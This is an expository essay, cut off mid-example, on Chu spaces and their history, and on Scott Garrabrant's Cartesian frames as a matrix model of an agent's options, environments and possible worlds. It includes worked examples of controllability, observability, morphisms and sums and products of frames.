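# Chu spaces as the mathematics of Cartesian frames

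## What a Chu space is and where the idea came from

A Chu space is a rectangular table, or matrix. Its rows stand for the members of one set and its columns for the members of another, and the entry at each crossing records what happens when that row meets that column. A small one, with only 0 and 1 as entries, looks like this:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| q | 0 | 0 | 1 |

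Michael Barr, a category theorist at McGill University, and his student Po-Hsiang Chu worked out the general construction behind such tables in the late 1970s, because Barr wanted more examples of a rare kind of category. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Scott Garrabrant interpreted the rows of the same tables as an agent's options, the columns as possible environments and the entries as possible worlds. He called the tables Cartesian frames.

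### Matrices and the maps between them

The entries of a Chu space come from a fixed set W, the *alphabet*, which is {0, 1} in the table above. A *Chu space* over W consists of a set A of points (the rows), a set E of states (the columns), and a function that assigns a letter of the alphabet, written a·e, to each point a and state e. *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces* (Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues, 1999) uses the words "points" and "states"; other authors prefer "objects" and "attributes". The sets may be infinite, the order of the rows and columns does not matter, and two rows may be identical.

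The maps from one such table to another are of most interest, and category theory is the language for describing them. A *category* is a collection of objects with arrows between them. An arrow from C to D and an arrow from D to G compose to give an arrow from C to G. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Sets and functions form a category, as do topological spaces and continuous functions.

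For Chu spaces the arrows are pairs of functions that run in opposite directions. Take two Chu spaces over the same alphabet, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A *morphism* from C to D is a function g from A to B, forward on points, together with a function h from F to E, backward on states, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f  for every a in A and every f in F.

The reversal is easiest to understand with one row a of C and one column f of D. They belong to different matrices, so there is no entry where they cross. Mapping f back into C gives the entry a · h(f), and mapping a forward into D gives the entry g(a) ⋆ f. The equation requires both entries to be the same letter.

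Morphisms compose by chaining the forward functions in one order and the backward functions in the reverse order. If (g′, h′) is a second morphism, from D to a space with states k and entries written with ⋄, then a · h(h′(k)) = g(a) ⋆ h′(k) = g′(g(a)) ⋄ k, so the composite satisfies the equation too. The identity morphism is a pair of identity functions. Chu spaces over W and their morphisms therefore form a category, Chu(W).

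### A worked case: continuity

A topological space is a set of points together with a family of subsets, called the open sets. The family must include the empty set, the whole set, and every union and every finite intersection of its members. The *preimage* of a set under a function is the set of points that the function sends into it. A function between two spaces is continuous if the preimage of every open set of the target is an open set of the source.

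The opening table is a topological space in this sense. Let x be the empty set, y the set {p} and z the set {p, q}, and let the entry be 1 when the point belongs to the open set. Here is a second space, with three points and four open sets:

| | ∅ | {1} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let g send the points 1 and 2 to p, and 3 to q. For the backward function try h(x) = ∅, h(y) = {1, 2} and h(z) = {1, 2, 3}. With three points in the source and three open sets in the target there are nine equations to check. Start with y. Point 1 lies in {1, 2}, so 1 · h(y) = 1, and g(1) ⋆ y is the entry of p under y, also 1. Point 2 gives 1 on both sides in the same way. Point 3 lies outside {1, 2}, which gives 0, and the entry of q under y is 0. Under x both sides are always 0, and under z always 1. The nine common values make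 a grid of their own:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row of this grid is a row of the two-point table, and every column is a column of the three-point table.

If g instead sends 1 and 3 to p, and 2 to q, the equations for y require a column of the three-point table that reads 1, 0, 1 from top to bottom. The table has no such column, so no h satisfies the equations. The function g is also discontinuous, because the preimage of {p} is {1, 3}, which is not open.

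The two failures are the same because the equation requires h(f) to be the preimage of f under g. When 0 and 1 record membership, a · h(f) = 1 means that a belongs to h(f), and g(a) ⋆ f = 1 means that g(a) belongs to f. Since h(f) must also be a column of the source, and those columns are its open sets, a suitable h exists exactly when every such preimage is open. nLab's *Chu construction* uses this argument to show that the morphisms between topological spaces, written as Chu spaces, are exactly the continuous functions.

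In *Altavista and Chu spaces* (1998), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Vaughan Pratt compares a Chu space to a dictionary whose words all have the same length. Pratt is the Stanford computer scientist who did most to develop the matrix case. A morphism is then a solved crossword like the grid above, with its vertical words from one dictionary and its horizontal words from the other. Pratt adds that deciding whether two dictionaries admit any solution is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast on every case as the dictionaries grow. Deciding whether any morphism exists between two given Chu spaces is therefore NP-complete too.

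### From Mackey's pairs to Pratt's programme

Barr spent the academic year 1975–76 at the ETH in Zürich, looking for categories with a strong form of duality. Finite-dimensional vector spaces are a good example. The linear maps between two such spaces form another such space, the linear maps from a space into the scalars form its dual, and the dual of the dual is isomorphic to the original space. Barr called categories with this pattern *star-autonomous*. In *The Chu Construction: History of an Idea*, Barr recalls that some familiar categories narrowly miss being star-autonomous. The maps between two finite abelian groups form a finite abelian group, but no single finite group can serve as the target that defines the duals. Locally compact abelian groups do have such a target, the circle, but there is no systematic way to make the maps between two of them into another locally compact abelian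 group.

By the end of the year Barr had about six examples, most of them built with laborious, ad hoc methods, and he worried that these were too few for such an elaborate theory. He found help in textbooks on topological vector spaces, which used a device called a pair. A pair consists of two vector spaces, E and E′, and a bilinear rule that assigns a number to each vector in E and each element of E′. The elements of E′ behave like measurements on the vectors in E. Barr first thought the device was Alexander Grothendieck's, but later traced it to George Mackey's doctoral work of 1942, published in 1945. Mackey had seen that one could work with "a linear space together with a distinguished family of linear functionals" in place of a topology, a remark Barr quotes in an earlier paper, *The Chu Construction* (1996).

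As far as Barr could discover, nobody had made these pairs into a category. The obvious maps consist of a linear function f that takes vectors forward and a linear function f′ that takes measurements backward, with ⟨fv, w⟩ = ⟨v, f′w⟩. This is the morphism equation again, with numbers as entries. Barr guessed at formulas for the object of maps and the tensor product, solved for the missing parts, and found that they worked. The formulas did not depend on vector spaces. Proving the general case took much tedious checking, which Chu, who needed a topic for a master's degree, did in a 1978 thesis. The thesis became an appendix to Barr's 1979 monograph on star-autonomous categories. The number of examples of such categories had gone, in Barr's words, "from six to infinity", but almost everyone, including Barr, then forgot about the construction.

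Interest returned in 1987 with linear logic, Jean-Yves Girard's system in which a proof may not freely copy or discard its assumptions. At a conference in Boulder, Colorado, that summer, it became clear that several people had independently recognised star-autonomous categories as models of the core of Girard's logic. According to de Paiva and Pratt's *Preface* to a volume of papers on Chu spaces (2006), Barr, Robert Seely, Martin Hyland and Valeria de Paiva all spoke on the subject, and Barr brought Girard a copy of the monograph.

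Researchers began studying plain matrices over a set in their own right a little later. Barr (1996) credits Pratt and Pratt's student Vineet Gupta with rediscovering the construction. De Paiva and Pratt give priority to Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher, who studied the matrix case under the name GAME in a 1991 paper that was the first to connect linear logic with games. Pratt had heard of Chu spaces in 1989 but, as he admits in *Reply to Simpson* (1997), did not grasp their significance until 1992. He and Gupta had designed a structure to model concurrent processes (programs whose parts run at the same time), and it turned out to be equivalent to the Chu spaces over {0, 1}. Over the next few years, Pratt argued that Chu spaces could represent practically every structure in mathematics.

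Pratt's 1997 message was a reply to a sceptical logician, Stephen Simpson, who had asked whether the half-life of Chu spaces would exceed five years. They have remained in use for much longer than that. *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (2009) lists applications in concurrency, hardware verification, game theory and fuzzy systems. Physicists still use both the matrices, as in *The logic of quantum mechanics* (2025), and the general construction, as in *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (2025). Barr concluded that the idea itself had "a number of midwives, but no real discoverer".

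### The general construction

Barr and Chu start from a category V with a symmetric tensor product ⊗, which combines two objects into one, and an object of maps between any two objects. V must also have pullbacks, which are used to single out the pairs of maps that satisfy an equation. The construction depends on a chosen object of V, written ⊥. An object of Chu(V, ⊥) is a pair of objects E and E′ of V with an arrow from E ⊗ E′ to ⊥, called the pairing. An arrow from (E, E′) to (F, F′) consists of an arrow f from E to F and an arrow f′ from F′ to E′. Applying f′ and then the pairing of (E, E′) must give the same arrow from E ⊗ F′ to ⊥ as applying f and then the pairing of (F, F′).

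When V is the category of sets, the tensor product of two sets is the set of their ordered pairs, and ⊥ can be any set W. An arrow from A × E to W assigns a letter to each pair (a, e), so it is a matrix. The two routes agree on a pair (a, f) when a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f. So Chu(Set, W), as most of the literature writes it, is Chu(W). When V is the category of vector spaces and ⊥ is the scalars, the construction gives the pairs that Barr found in the textbooks. In the degenerate case where W has one letter, the equation always holds and a Chu space is only a pair of sets. Barr thinks someone should have discovered the construction from this case, without help from Mackey, and notes that nobody did.

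### Transposition and star-autonomy

Exchanging the rows and columns of a Chu space C gives its *dual*, C*, whose points are the states of C and whose states are the points of C. A morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes a morphism (h, g) from D* to C*, because the equation it must satisfy is the same with its sides exchanged. Transposing twice restores the original space. Chu(W) is therefore *self-dual*, meaning that reversing all its arrows gives a copy of the same category, so every general theorem about Chu spaces has a dual version that needs no separate proof.

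Topological spaces lack this symmetry. Transposing the opening table makes x, y and z the points, and the columns then pick out the sets {y, z} and {z}. The result is still a Chu space, but it isn't a topological space, because a topology has to include the empty set and the whole set. Several classical dualities are forms of transposition. One is Stone duality, which matches Boolean algebras with certain compact spaces. According to nLab, when a Boolean algebra and its matching space are written as matrices, each is the transpose of the other.

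Star-autonomy is a stronger property than self-duality. A star-autonomous category has a tensor product C ⊗ D and, for any two objects, an object of maps D ⊸ G, such that arrows from C ⊗ D to G correspond one to one with arrows from C to D ⊸ G. The dual of C is the object of maps from C into one fixed object, the *dualizing object*. In Chu(W) this is a table with a single column and one row for each letter, where the row for w contains w. For a morphism from C into this table, the backward function has only one column to map, so it picks out a single column e of C, and the equation then forces g(a) = a · e. There is therefore one such morphism for each column of C, as there should be if the columns of C are the points of its dual.

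A star-autonomous category that has all limits (such as products) automatically has all colimits (such as sums), as *On Monadic Vector-Valued Integration* (2024) notes. The operations also satisfy the laws of linear logic, which Pratt calls the natural logic of Chu spaces in *The notion of Chu space* (1997).

### What the matrices can represent

Pratt's larger claim rests on embeddings like the one for topological spaces. Such an embedding is *faithful* if different maps between two structures remain different as morphisms, and *full* if the matrices admit no morphisms beyond those. When both hold, one can replace the structures by their matrices and lose nothing. With the alphabet {0, 1} the recipe is nearly always the same: the rows are the elements of the structure, and the columns are its structure-preserving maps into a suitable two-element object. nLab works through a number of cases,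 among them these:

| Structure | Columns of the matrix |
|---|---|
| Sets | all subsets |
| Topological spaces | open sets |
| Partially ordered sets | upward-closed subsets |
| Vector spaces over the two-element field | linear maps into that field |
| Boolean algebras | homomorphisms into the two-element algebra |

Chu spaces over larger alphabets can represent more kinds of structure. Lafont and Streicher used them to represent vector spaces over an arbitrary field. Pratt showed that structures defined by a relation among n elements can be represented over an alphabet of 2ⁿ letters. Eight letters are therefore enough for groups, since multiplication relates three elements, the two factors and their product. Pratt later proved that every small category embeds in the Chu spaces over some alphabet, provided the alphabet can be as large as the category itself.

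These theorems are impressive, but because almost anything can be represented as a Chu space, knowing that something can be tells us very little about it. In a topological space, any union of open sets is open because the definition of a topology requires it. The definition of a Chu space has no such requirement, so anyone who wants structure in the matrix has to add it.

Most of this work uses a two-letter alphabet, which nLab's *Chu spaces, simple examples* describes as the usual case. Some of the deeper results are specific to this case. Devarajan and colleagues, for example, matched the proofs of a fragment of linear logic one to one with a class of transformations between Chu spaces, but only over {0, 1}. Garrabrant's alphabet is a set of possible worlds and can have any size. Morphisms, transposition and star-autonomy work over every alphabet, so they carry over to Cartesian frames,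 but a theorem proved only for two letters would need a new proof.

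## How to write an agent's choices as a Chu space

Most formal models of an agent start with its inputs and outputs. In the *cybernetic* model, the environment supplies an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the two keep alternating. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a rational agent, follows this pattern. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to replace the cybernetic model. Garrabrant and Abram Demski had argued in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that such models put the agent outside the world it acts on, whereas a real agent is a physical part of that world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also objects that the usual models fix one division of the world into variables, so a modeller has to decide at the start whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

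Garrabrant's remedy was to assume only that an agent can freely choose between options, that these options correspond in some way to histories of the world, and that there is some standard for when two histories count as the same. He then has to derive inputs, outputs and time from these assumptions. He compares this to a problem in game theory. The *extensive form* of a game is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. The *normal form* is a table of complete strategies and their outcomes. Converting the tree into the table is routine, but Garrabrant wants to do the reverse and recover facts about timing and knowledge from the table alone.

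The bare table is a Chu space, with these readings:

| Chu space | Cartesian frame |
|---|---|
| alphabet | set W of possible worlds |
| point (row) | option of the agent |
| state (column) | possible environment |
| entry a·e | world that results from option a in environment e |

A frame still has a sharp line between agent and environment, but the line is part of the description, so a modeller can put many frames on the same W with the line in different places. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts frames as its model of agents because they have many of the benefits of both "dualistic and embedded models". I would credit any embeddedness in the theory to the comparison of several frames, since a single frame is as dualistic as AIXI.

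### Building the matrix

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny.

The modeller begins with the set W, which needs only four worlds here: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). A property of the world is a subset of W, so "it rains" is the set {ur, nr}. The agent can neither control nor observe anything that W omits, such as wet socks, which no subset of these four worlds represents. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) also allows the members of W to be numbers that measure how much the agent likes each outcome.

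The next step is to list the agent's options, which are the rows. Garrabrant calls them "possible ways the agent can choose to be" rather than "actions". A row can be a single act, such as carrying the umbrella, or a whole policy, such as carrying it only if it rains. This choice matters more than any other, because a frame has no separate place for information. If the rows are single acts, the agent chooses without seeing any signal. To model an agent that sees a signal first, the modeller uses policies as rows, and with k acts and n possible signals there are kⁿ of them. Game theorists treat a player who moves second in the same way. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) defines that player's strategies as all the functions from the first player's strategies to the second player's possible moves.

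The columns are the environments, which cover everything relevant that the agent does not choose, and the matrix must have an entry for every combination of option and environment. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a second one. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild use the standard matrix, whose columns are "money in the closed box" and "no money". That matrix must have an entry for taking both boxes and finding the closed one full, even if the predictor never errs. But Garrabrant also describes the environment as the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". On that reading, a modeller could use a single column, the rule that the box is full exactly when the agent takes it alone. The agent then controls whether the box is full, which it does not in the standard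 matrix. Both are legitimate frames, so the formalism does not settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem.

Filling in the entries is mostly routine, but each entry must be exactly one world. If a coin toss affects the result, the modeller has to split the column into one for heads and one for tails.

The last step is to merge duplicates. Two rows a and a′ are duplicates if a·e = a′·e for every environment e, and duplicate columns are defined likewise. If the agent owns a red umbrella and a blue one, their rows are identical and become one, because the four worlds do not differ by umbrella colour. A modeller who cares about the colour has to enlarge W. Garrabrant and colleagues justify merging by arguing that two acts with exactly the same outcomes are, for the agent, the same act. One pass is enough, because columns that differ do so in some row, and a copy of that row survives the merging.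 The result is the frame's *biextensional collapse*, and two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses are the same up to relabelling.

### Three umbrella frames

With no forecast, the agent simply carries the umbrella or does not:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

If the agent knows the weather before it decides, the rows are policies. Two acts and two signals give four of them:

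| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry | ur | us |
| never carry | nr | ns |
| carry only in rain | ur | ns |
| carry only in sun | nr | us |

Finally, Garrabrant adds an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. There is then no fact about the umbrella, only a fifth world, m:

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| always carry | ur | us | m |
| never carry | nr | ns | m |
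| carry only in rain | ur | ns | m |
| carry only in sun | nr | us | m |

Garrabrant replaces outputs with facts that the agent can make true or false. A set S of worlds is *ensurable* if some row lies wholly inside S, *preventable* if some row lies wholly outside it, and *controllable* if it is both. To ensure or prevent S, the agent must choose a row that guarantees the result in every environment.

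Observation replaces input. A set S is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a that copies a₀ when the world is in S and a₁ when it is not. In symbols, for every environment e:

- if a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e;
- if a·e is not in S, then a·e = a₁·e.

Merging duplicates does not affect any of these properties, because the definitions depend only on the entries. The empty set and W itself are observable in every frame, since a₁ or a₀ will serve as a. Leaving those two out, the slides of a talk by Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, give these results:

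| Frame | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|
| no forecast | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | none |
| weather known | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} | {ur, nr}, {us, ns} |
| meteor added | none | {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, {m}, and the union of any two of these |

Without a forecast, the agent controls only whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure the larger set {ur, us, nr} by carrying the umbrella, but it cannot prevent that set, because both rows contain at least one of its elements. Rain is not observable. If a₀ is "umbrella" and a₁ is "no umbrella", the agent would need the row ur, ns, which does not exist.

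The known-weather frame has that row and the row for every other combination, so rain and sun become observable. The agent also gains control over whether its umbrella matches the weather, the set {ur, ns}. Garrabrant points out that one could treat "match the weather" and "mismatch it" as the basic options and build "always carry" from them, instead of starting with carrying and not carrying, as seems natural, and the matrix would be the same.

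The definition of observability is strict, however. If we delete the row "carry only in sun", rain is no longer observable, even though the agent can still choose to carry its umbrella only when it rains. A modeller who leaves out unreasonable policies like this one may therefore wrongly conclude that a well-informed agent observes nothing.

### The meteor

A set S is controllable only if one row lies wholly inside it and another lies wholly outside it. In the meteor frame, every row contains m. If S contains m, no row lies wholly outside it, and if S does not contain m, no row lies wholly inside it. So no set is controllable. The matrix contains no probabilities, so this holds even if the chance of a meteor is one in a billion.

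The agent can still ensure {ur, us, m}, the property that it carries an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. A classification from coalition logic, the study of what groups of players can force, therefore describes the situation better than "nothing is controllable" does. *Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026) defines what a coalition can enforce exactly as Garrabrant defines ensurable sets, and distinguishes four cases according to whether the coalition can force a proposition, its negation, both or neither. The case where it can force both, called Full Control, is Garrabrant's controllability. Before the meteor, the agent has Full Control over {ur, us}. Afterwards it has Adverse Determination, since it can keep the world out of {ur, us} but cannot ensure that the world is in it. Over rain it has Full Inability in all three frames, since it can force neither rain nor its absence.

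Garrabrant considers counting everything ensurable as an output, which would avoid the odd result, but keeps controllability because it behaves better in other ways. The agent also regains control if the modeller *assumes* there is no meteor, which means deleting the meteor column and leaving the known-weather frame.

Even more strangely, the agent "observes" a meteor that prevented it from being born. To check this, take S = {m} and any two options a₀ and a₁. The agent needs an option that matches a₀ if the meteor strikes and a₁ otherwise. The option a₁ already does this, because all the options agree in the meteor column. The condition therefore holds even if the agent perceives nothing.

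The same thing happens whenever an agent has only one option. An agent that always carries an umbrella has the single row ur, us, and every subset of W is observable because the only policy to copy is that row itself. Adding the row nr, ns gives the no-forecast frame, where rain is no longer observable. Extra options can therefore remove observations, though they can never remove control. At the other extreme, an agent that chooses both the umbrella and the weather has four rows and one column. All fourteen subsets of W other than the empty set and W are controllable, and none of them is observable. Garrabrant uses "observable" to mean what an agent can condition its choices on, not what it sees or knows.

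### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

The pattern in these examples is a theorem, which follows from a lemma about columns.

**Lemma.** If S is observable, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it.

Suppose instead that some column e is mixed. Then some option a₀ has a₀·e outside S, and some option a₁ has a₁·e inside S. Because S is observable, some option a matches a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

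**Theorem.** If the frame has at least one environment, no set is both controllable and observable.

If S is controllable, then one row lies wholly inside S and another lies wholly outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so it has an entry in S and an entry outside S. By the lemma, S is not observable.

The theorem requires at least one column. In a frame with options but no environments, the rows have no entries, so every row vacuously lies both inside and outside every set, and every set is both controllable and observable.

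The contradiction in the lemma resembles the sentence "this sentence is false". If an agent could both affect whether S holds and condition its choices on S, it could adopt the policy of making S false whenever S is true. Garrabrant takes the result as a hint of time, in which what an agent can observe comes before what it can control.

The lemma's converse fails. In the no-forecast frame, the rain column lies wholly inside {ur, nr} and the sun column wholly outside it, so the environment alone determines whether it rains. Yet rain is not observable, because the agent lacks the policies that would respond to the weather.

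The lemma also implies that if an agent can both ensure and observe a set S, then S is inevitable. Since the agent can ensure S, some row lies entirely inside S, so every column has an entry in S. By the lemma, every column then lies entirely inside S, and so does the whole matrix.

### What the matrix leaves out

A frame contains no probabilities or utilities, and it doesn't specify which option the agent will take. Game theorists have long studied the same kind of object, which they call a *game form*, a table of strategies and outcomes without the players' preferences. *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (Vannucci 2024) shows that several categories of game forms are isomorphic to parts of the category of Chu spaces over a two-letter alphabet. Garrabrant instead uses the set of outcomes as the alphabet.

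Garrabrant deliberately left out utilities and facts about behaviour, and thought they could be added later. Decision theorists usually take a set of acts as given and ask which is best. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to study first how the acts change with the level of description and how the acts of several agents combine.

Utility is the easier addition. A function from W to the real numbers turns each entry into a number, and a pair of such functions, one for the agent and one for the environment, gives the normal form of a two-player game. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who chooses between a seaside road and a highway, with the entries measuring how much she likes the result:

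| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither road is better in both rain and sun, so the matrix alone does not determine which one to take. The seaside road's utility is 4 lower in rain and 2 higher in sun, so its expected utility is higher exactly when sun is more than twice as probable as rain. Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over environments as future work.

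Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied part of this in 2021 by comparing frames with his own formalism. *“Generalised” models* defines a *generalised model* as a set of features (such as temperature, with its possible values), a set of environments, and a possibly incomplete probability distribution Q over the environments. An environment here is a full combination of feature values, not just a column. To write a frame as such a model, Armstrong takes the option, the column and the world as three features, so the environments are triples (a, e, w). Q is positive when a·e = w and zero otherwise. The no-forecast frame gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 triples, four of them with positive weight.

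We recover the frame from a model by recording only which weights are positive and discarding their sizes. Armstrong shows that this is a functor (a map between categories that respects composition) from these models to Chu(W), and that every frame and every morphism arises this way. Models that differ only in the sizes of their positive weights therefore have the same frame. For example, a model with a 10% chance of rain and one with a 90% chance both reduce to the same umbrella matrix.

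Since Q also covers the rows, it gives each option a probability and can link options to columns. It can therefore represent a good but fallible predictor in Newcomb's problem, but not a perfect one in the standard matrix, because Q must be positive for every pair of option and column. This representation still does not include utility.

Armstrong's morphisms must also respect the probabilities. They are relations between the environments of two models, and no set of environments in either model may have more weight than the set it is related to in the other. Updating on evidence is a morphism, but replacing Q with a more accurate distribution over the same environments is not, which Armstrong lists as one of the formalism's shortcomings. In a later post, *Generalised models*, he drops the separate set of environments and aims to also allow imperfect correspondences between models.

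## How to compare and combine Cartesian frames

The morphisms of Chu(W) can compare two frames over the same set W of worlds, even if their rows and columns differ in number and labels. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant interprets a morphism (g, h) from C to D as a way for C's agent to play D's game.

Suppose C's agent picks option a and D's environment is f. The morphism equation, a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, guarantees that we get the same world whether we translate a into D's option g(a) or f into C's environment h(f). These worlds fill a crossword grid like the one for continuous functions, with a row for each of C's options and a column for each of D's environments. The grid is itself a frame, in which C's agent faces D's environment. Two large random frames will typically have no morphism between them.

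### Strength

If there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can ensure whatever C's agent can ensure. This is because if a · e is in S for every e in E, then g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) is in S for every f in F.

The same argument applied to the complement of S covers prevention, and therefore control. So Garrabrant interprets a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's, because D's agent can copy any strategy of C's agent. This interpretation works well in a zero-sum game, where only guarantees against a hostile opponent matter.

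A morphism requires more than a longer list of ensurable sets, however. Compare the umbrella frame without a forecast to a frame in which the weather depends on the umbrella:

| | rain only if carried | rain only if not carried |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | ns | nr |

Each row contains the same worlds as before, so the two agents can ensure the same sets. A morphism from the old frame to this one would have to send each option to itself, since the two rows have no world in common. The first column of the new grid, ur, ns, would then have to be a column of the old frame, and it isn't one. So there is no such morphism, and a similar check rules out one in the other direction.

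Consider again the driver who chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and suppose that she can also take a country road, worth 3 to her in rain and 6 otherwise:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Sending each road and each kind of weather to itself gives a morphism from the two-road frame to this one. There is no morphism back, because it would have to send the country road to one of the two old roads. The equation would then require every entry in that old road's row to appear in the country road's row, but the old roads' entries are all 1, 5 or 7, and the country road's row contains only 3 and 6.

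This depends on the numbers. If the country road were worth 5 in cloud, we could map all three roads to the highway and every kind of weather to cloud. Both sides of the equation would then always be 5, and the driver with two roads would count as at least as strong as the driver with three.

### Why "stronger" mixes two ideas

Garrabrant has a smaller example of the same problem. Let C be the frame

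| | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₀ | w₀ |
| a₁ | w₀ | w₁ |

and let D be the frame whose only entry is w₀. In C, the default is w₀, and the agent and the environment can reach w₁ only by "shaking hands" on it.

A morphism from D to C sends D's only option to a₀ and both columns of C to D's only column. The equation holds because every entry in row a₀ is w₀. A morphism from C to D sends both of C's options to D's only option, and D's only column to e₀. The equation holds again because every entry in column e₀ is w₀. Yet the frames are different, since w₁ occurs in C but not in D.

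D is what remains of C if the agent commits to a₀, and also what remains if the environment promises e₀. A commitment weakens the agent by removing options, while a promise strengthens it by removing environments it could face. Garrabrant concludes that "stronger" conflates having more options with facing less interference. An agent that wants w₁ would much rather be in C, but both frames have the same ensurable sets, which are the sets that contain w₀.

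Two frames may not be comparable when each is stronger in a different way. Garrabrant describes a student who is deciding whether to study for a test. Yesterday she also had the option of copying someone's answers for a sure A+, so yesterday's matrix has an extra row. If she knew today that her teacher was demanding, her matrix would lose the column for a typical teacher. Either change gives a stronger frame than the one she has today, but there is no morphism in either direction between the two resulting frames.

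### When two frames are equivalent

Morphisms in both directions are not enough for equivalence, so we also need a condition on their compositions. Two morphisms from C to D, (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁), are *homotopic* if (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. In the crossword, g₀ determines the rows of the first morphism's grid and h₁ determines the columns of the second's, so (g₀, h₁) is a morphism exactly when the two grids are the same.

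C and D are *homotopy equivalent* if there are morphisms from C to D and from D to C whose composites, in both orders, are homotopic to the identity. The grid of the identity on C is C's own matrix, so the round trip from C to D and back must send each row to a row with the same entries and each column to a column with the same entries.

This explains why homotopy equivalence coincides with biextensional equivalence, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove in an appendix. If we have merged all duplicates, every round trip is an identity, so the functions are one-to-one relabellings. Conversely, every frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse. In one direction, we send each row to the merged row that contains it, and in the other, we send each merged row to any of its members. Columns work the same way. In the handshake example, the round trip from C through D gives a grid filled with w₀, which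 is not C's matrix.

### How hard it is to find a morphism

Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether there is a morphism between two frames, and conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete. It is NP-complete, which already followed from a remark Pratt made about crosswords in 1998. There is also a short direct proof for finite frames.

It is easy to check a proposed pair of functions, so the problem belongs to NP. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, start from a known NP-complete problem: given a network of points joined by edges, can we colour the points with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour? Build two frames from the network:

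- C has a row for each point, and a column for each edge together with two different colours for its ends.
- D has a row for each point together with a colour, and a column for each edge.

Each entry is labelled with its point and its edge, and also with the point's colour if the point lies on that edge. A morphism from C to D is a grid with a row for each point and a column for each edge, where each row is a row of D and each column is a column of C. The labels ensure that each row and column matches its own point or edge. Each row then gives its point a single colour, and each column gives the two ends of its edge different colours. A morphism therefore exists exactly when three colours are enough to colour the graph this way.

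### Sums and products

Frames can also be combined. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames, and write A ⊔ B for the disjoint union of A and B, which contains the members of both sets and keeps them distinct even if they share names.

| Operation | Options | Environments | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum, C ⊕ D | A ⊔ B | pairs (e, f) | a · e for an option a from A, b ⋆ f for an option b from B |
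| product, C & D | pairs (a, b) | E ⊔ F | a · e for an environment e from E, b ⋆ f for an environment f from F |
| tensor, C ⊗ D | pairs (a, b) | morphisms (g, h) from C to D* | a · h(b), which equals b ⋆ g(a) |

Garrabrant illustrates the operations in *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) with a mining robot, a drilling robot and an AI supervisor that can override either one. In the sum, the supervisor decides which robot to control and then chooses its action, while the other robot runs on its own. In the product, something in the supervisor's environment, such as a human operator, decides which robot the supervisor controls. In the tensor, the supervisor controls both robots at once.

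An option in the sum of two frames is an option from either frame, so each environment in the sum must specify a response to options from both. An option in the product is a plan for both frames, because the agent does not decide which one arises.

The sum's agent is the weakest agent that is stronger than both originals. More exactly, given a morphism from C to a frame G and another from D to G, exactly one morphism from C ⊕ D to G agrees with both. Category theorists call such an object a *coproduct*. The product is its mirror image, and its agent is the strongest agent that is weaker than both originals.

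Each operation has a frame that leaves any other frame unchanged when combined with it. For the sum, this is 0, which has one environment and no options. For the product, it is ⊤, which has one option and no environments. There is exactly one morphism from 0 to any frame, so 0 is the *initial* object, and exactly one from any frame to ⊤, so ⊤ is the *terminal* object. The slides for Garrabrant's talk mistakenly call ⊤ initial. On the strength reading, ⊤ has the strongest agent, but only because it has no environment in which anything could go wrong.

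### Observing the weather as a product

Split the umbrella problem into two frames with one column each:

| | rain |
|---|---|
| umbrella | ur |
| no umbrella | nr |

| | sun |
|---|---|
| umbrella | us |
| no umbrella | ns |

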